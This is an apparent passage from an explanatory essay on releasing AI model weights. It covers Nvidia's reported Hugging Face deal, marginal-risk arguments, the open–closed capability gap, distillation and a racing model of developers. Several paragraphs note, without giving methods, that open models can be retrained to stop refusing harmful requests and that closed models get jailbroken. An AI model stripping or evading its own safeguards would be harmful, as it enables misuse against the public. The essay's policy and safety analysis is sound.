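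Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* relays a Reuters report that US Justice Department officials have asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and that users won't need Nvidia chips. But The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) mentions a fear that Nvidia could make models on the site run fastest on its own hardware.

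Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, answered that anyone who is unhappy can copy its open-source software and start again, as SiliconANGLE reported. That is true of the software, but a rival site would also have to store the models and persuade millions of people to move. Nvidia would then own the most important meeting place for open models while also dominating the market for the chips that run them. (GLM-5 is a partial exception to that dominance, since Zhipu trained it entirely on Huawei's chips.)

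Nvidia's promises also depend on who runs the company. Jensen Huang, who had championed open weights, resigned as chief executive in November 2026, and Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reported doubts about whether his successor would champion them too. Huang was back in the job by early December, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Huang confirms Nvidia's 'nonpublic' deal with China*.

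Having one main site for sharing models, Hugging Face, has a safety benefit because the site can remove models that people have modified for harmful purposes. Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual offenders, though determined ones can find a copy elsewhere. Removal would be much harder if people shared models through fifty sites of similar size.

### What does one more open model add?

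A developer that keeps its model weights closed can ban a user it catches planning an attack and strengthen safeguards it finds to be weak. Amodei's main objection to open weights is that the developer can do neither after release. Users can also retrain an open model until it stops refusing harmful requests. Most don't want to, but a few determined ones could be enough to cause harm. The unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic developer effectively decides for everyone, is especially dangerous here because a release can't be undone.

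Defenders of open release reply that critics should count only the marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what existing models, search engines and textbooks make possible. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out this test in 2024 and concluded that there was too little research to apply it properly.

Marginal risk is a fair way to judge a single release but a poor way to judge a long series of them. Suppose each new model makes some kind of attack 10% more likely, and a regulator accepts every increase as small. After ten releases, the attack is $1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$ times as likely as at the start. The test is also easier to pass for developers who release later, because once one developer has released a dangerous model, another can truthfully say that its own adds little risk. The clause about rivals in OpenAI's safety framework has the same weakness.

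Closed models can also fail, since people jailbreak them and thieves could steal their weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. A stolen model would probably be better than any that defenders could download.

This gives some support to the claim in Nvidia's letter that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. The claim is fairly persuasive for software, where defenders who find a flaw first can fix it, sometimes within days. Amodei doubts that it holds for biology. In a reply Anthropic published, he worried that a capable model could help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while defences take years even when everything goes well. Developers could instead give vetted defenders access to a closed model, but then the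 developers would decide who counts as a defender.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, Amodei calls models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says Anthropic has never asked for a ban. He wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The signatories of the July letter admit that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. In practice, the two sides disagree about which models are too dangerous to release and who should decide.

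### Safeguards that survive modification

Developers add most safeguards after a model has learned the dangerous material, so a little retraining can bring the harmful behaviour back. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the data before training. Their models, which had about 7 billion parameters, resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text, more than ten times better than earlier defences. But the models could still use dangerous information if a person or a search tool supplied it. Bengio and colleagues add that filtering may also remove useful abilities.

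Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the model to make it as dangerous as possible, and reported that even this version did not reach the company's threshold for high capability. The test showed that gpt-oss wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous, which is reassuring, but it didn't show that the model's safeguards would hold. The same test would give a worse result for a more capable model.

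As of early 2026, people could still disable safeguards by retraining a model on harmful examples, and researchers had no reliable way to measure how well a safeguard would survive a real attack. When deciding whether to publish a model's weights, a developer should therefore assume that somebody will remove the safeguards.

### How far behind are open models?

Bengio and colleagues published a chart, based on Epoch AI's capability index, showing the best open-weight models about a year behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's 2026 figure for the gap was about four months. The index used 39 benchmarks for the chart and more than 50 later, so part of the change may come from the different set of benchmarks.

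A small gap between closed and open models helps users who want an alternative. A hospital, for example, gives up little by switching to an open model. But a small gap also shortens the warning period for misuse, which runs from when a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model until anyone can download a model with the same ability. If a defence takes 24 months to build after the ability first appears, a 12-month gap leaves people exposed for 12 months, and a 4-month gap leaves them exposed for 20.

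A general index may not measure any particular danger well, though. An open model that is four months behind on average could be much further behind in biology, or not behind at all. The gap also applies only to the best open models, while most downloads are of small, less capable ones.

How long the gap lasts depends partly on the closed developers. Some followers catch up through distillation, which means training their own models on a leading model's answers. Amodei wants to stop industrial-scale distillation, while the signatories of Nvidia's letter defend distillation as a normal research technique and want the law to deal separately with unlawful copying. If open developers rely heavily on distillation, their models are less independent than they look. These models could inherit some of the closed models' mistakes, and they might fall further behind if closed developers found a way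 to block distillation.

### Would publishing everything stop the race?

Openness might also reduce the pressure to rush. In Gan's model of racing developers, it removes that pressure completely, but only if every developer has to immediately publish every discovery about making models more capable. That is a far more extreme form of openness than releasing weights.

All $N$ developers then work from the same shared knowledge and reach each milestone together, so nobody can win the prize by hurrying. Publishing also makes each developer take full account of the danger its research adds. Suppose that if all the developers did slightly more research, the hazard would rise by $h$ and they would all finish $m$ months sooner. If only one of them does it, the shared frontier moves $1/N$ as far. That developer adds $h/N$ to the hazard, and its profits arrive $m/N$ months sooner, which is worth $rm/N$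 to it. It stops adding research when

$$\frac{h}{N} = \frac{rm}{N}, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{h}{m} = r.$$

This is the same hurdle as under a common rule. If developers keep their findings private, a developer that does more research still adds only $h/N$ to the hazard but finishes the full $m$ months sooner. Its hurdle is then $Nr$, even without a prize for finishing first.

In Gan's model with three developers, removing the prize alone would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. Publishing everything would cut it to 6%, the same as a common rule. Goldstein and Salib worry that companies won't pay for inventions they can't profit from, but in Gan's model this weaker incentive is what slows the race.

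Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this ideal:

- They come late, so the developer keeps a head start. With Gan's numbers, a four-month lead over two level rivals raises a developer's chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 40%.
- Developers keep some of their research private and can still use it to get ahead.
- Foreign rivals can read whatever a developer publishes. The model includes only domestic ones.

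Releasing weights is even further from the ideal, because it gives others the finished model but much less information about how the developer built it. Gan's model also covers only the risk that developers lose control of their AI, so it omits misuse, the main objection to open release. If anything, it supports developers sharing findings with each other more than it supports releasing finished models to everyone.

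Partial openness might make the race faster. In July 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, which, according to Axios, prompted the industry's letter. A closed developer can charge a high price only until a cheap model catches up. An extra month of safety testing uses up a twelfth of that period if catching up takes 12 months, but a quarter if it takes four.

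But open rivals also make winning less valuable. In Gan's main case, the prize is worth three times the business that each developer would keep anyway. If competition from open models cut the prize to the value of that business, the hurdle for three developers would fall from 8.3% to 4.5% a month, and they would race less.

The effect of open release on racing depends on what developers are racing for. If the reward is a few months of high prices, competition from open models probably makes them hurry. If it is lasting dominance, open models could reduce the pressure to race by making dominance impossible, though a model four months behind might not prevent dominance if the leader's AI had begun to improve itself.

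### Between open and closed

A developer can release a model in stages, to larger and larger groups. OpenAI staged its 2019 release of GPT-2 by model size instead, publishing bigger versions over nine months while it watched for misuse. Staged release gives people time to find problems, but a small version may not reveal what a bigger one can do.

A developer can also sell a model as a closed service first and publish the weights later. In August 2025, xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, which had been its best model the year before. By the time of such a release, the developer knows how people have tried to misuse the model, and better open models may already exist, so the release adds little risk. Users get a copy that nobody can withdraw, though not of the newest model.

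Developers can also let researchers study a model without releasing it to the public. Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers give auditors full access before an open release. Giving researchers the same access to closed models would provide much of the outside scrutiny that Mozilla's signatories wanted, as long as the developer didn't choose all the researchers. But it wouldn't help a hospital whose supplier had gone down.

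Konwinski proposes a bigger change, a research commons paid for by governments, philanthropists and companies. It would give scientists from many institutions frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models. LAION's 2023 petition had asked for much the same. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and he rejects "openness at all costs", but he objects to a few companies deciding who can do frontier research. Fortune (2025) reported a more modest appeal from ten technology executives and investors, who wanted public data sets and incentives to develop small models. It also described plans for Current AI, an initiative to fund such projects.

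A commons could train evaluators who don't depend on a developer's goodwill. Konwinski expects a shortage of money to push its researchers towards unusual designs, so its models might also make different mistakes. If the commons trained frontier models, thieves would have one more place to steal them from, and the commons would have to decide which ones to publish.

A commons may never have enough money to train frontier models. Konwinski estimates that the full cost of training a new one is billions of dollars, and admits that a commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. Current AI started in 2025 with $400 million.
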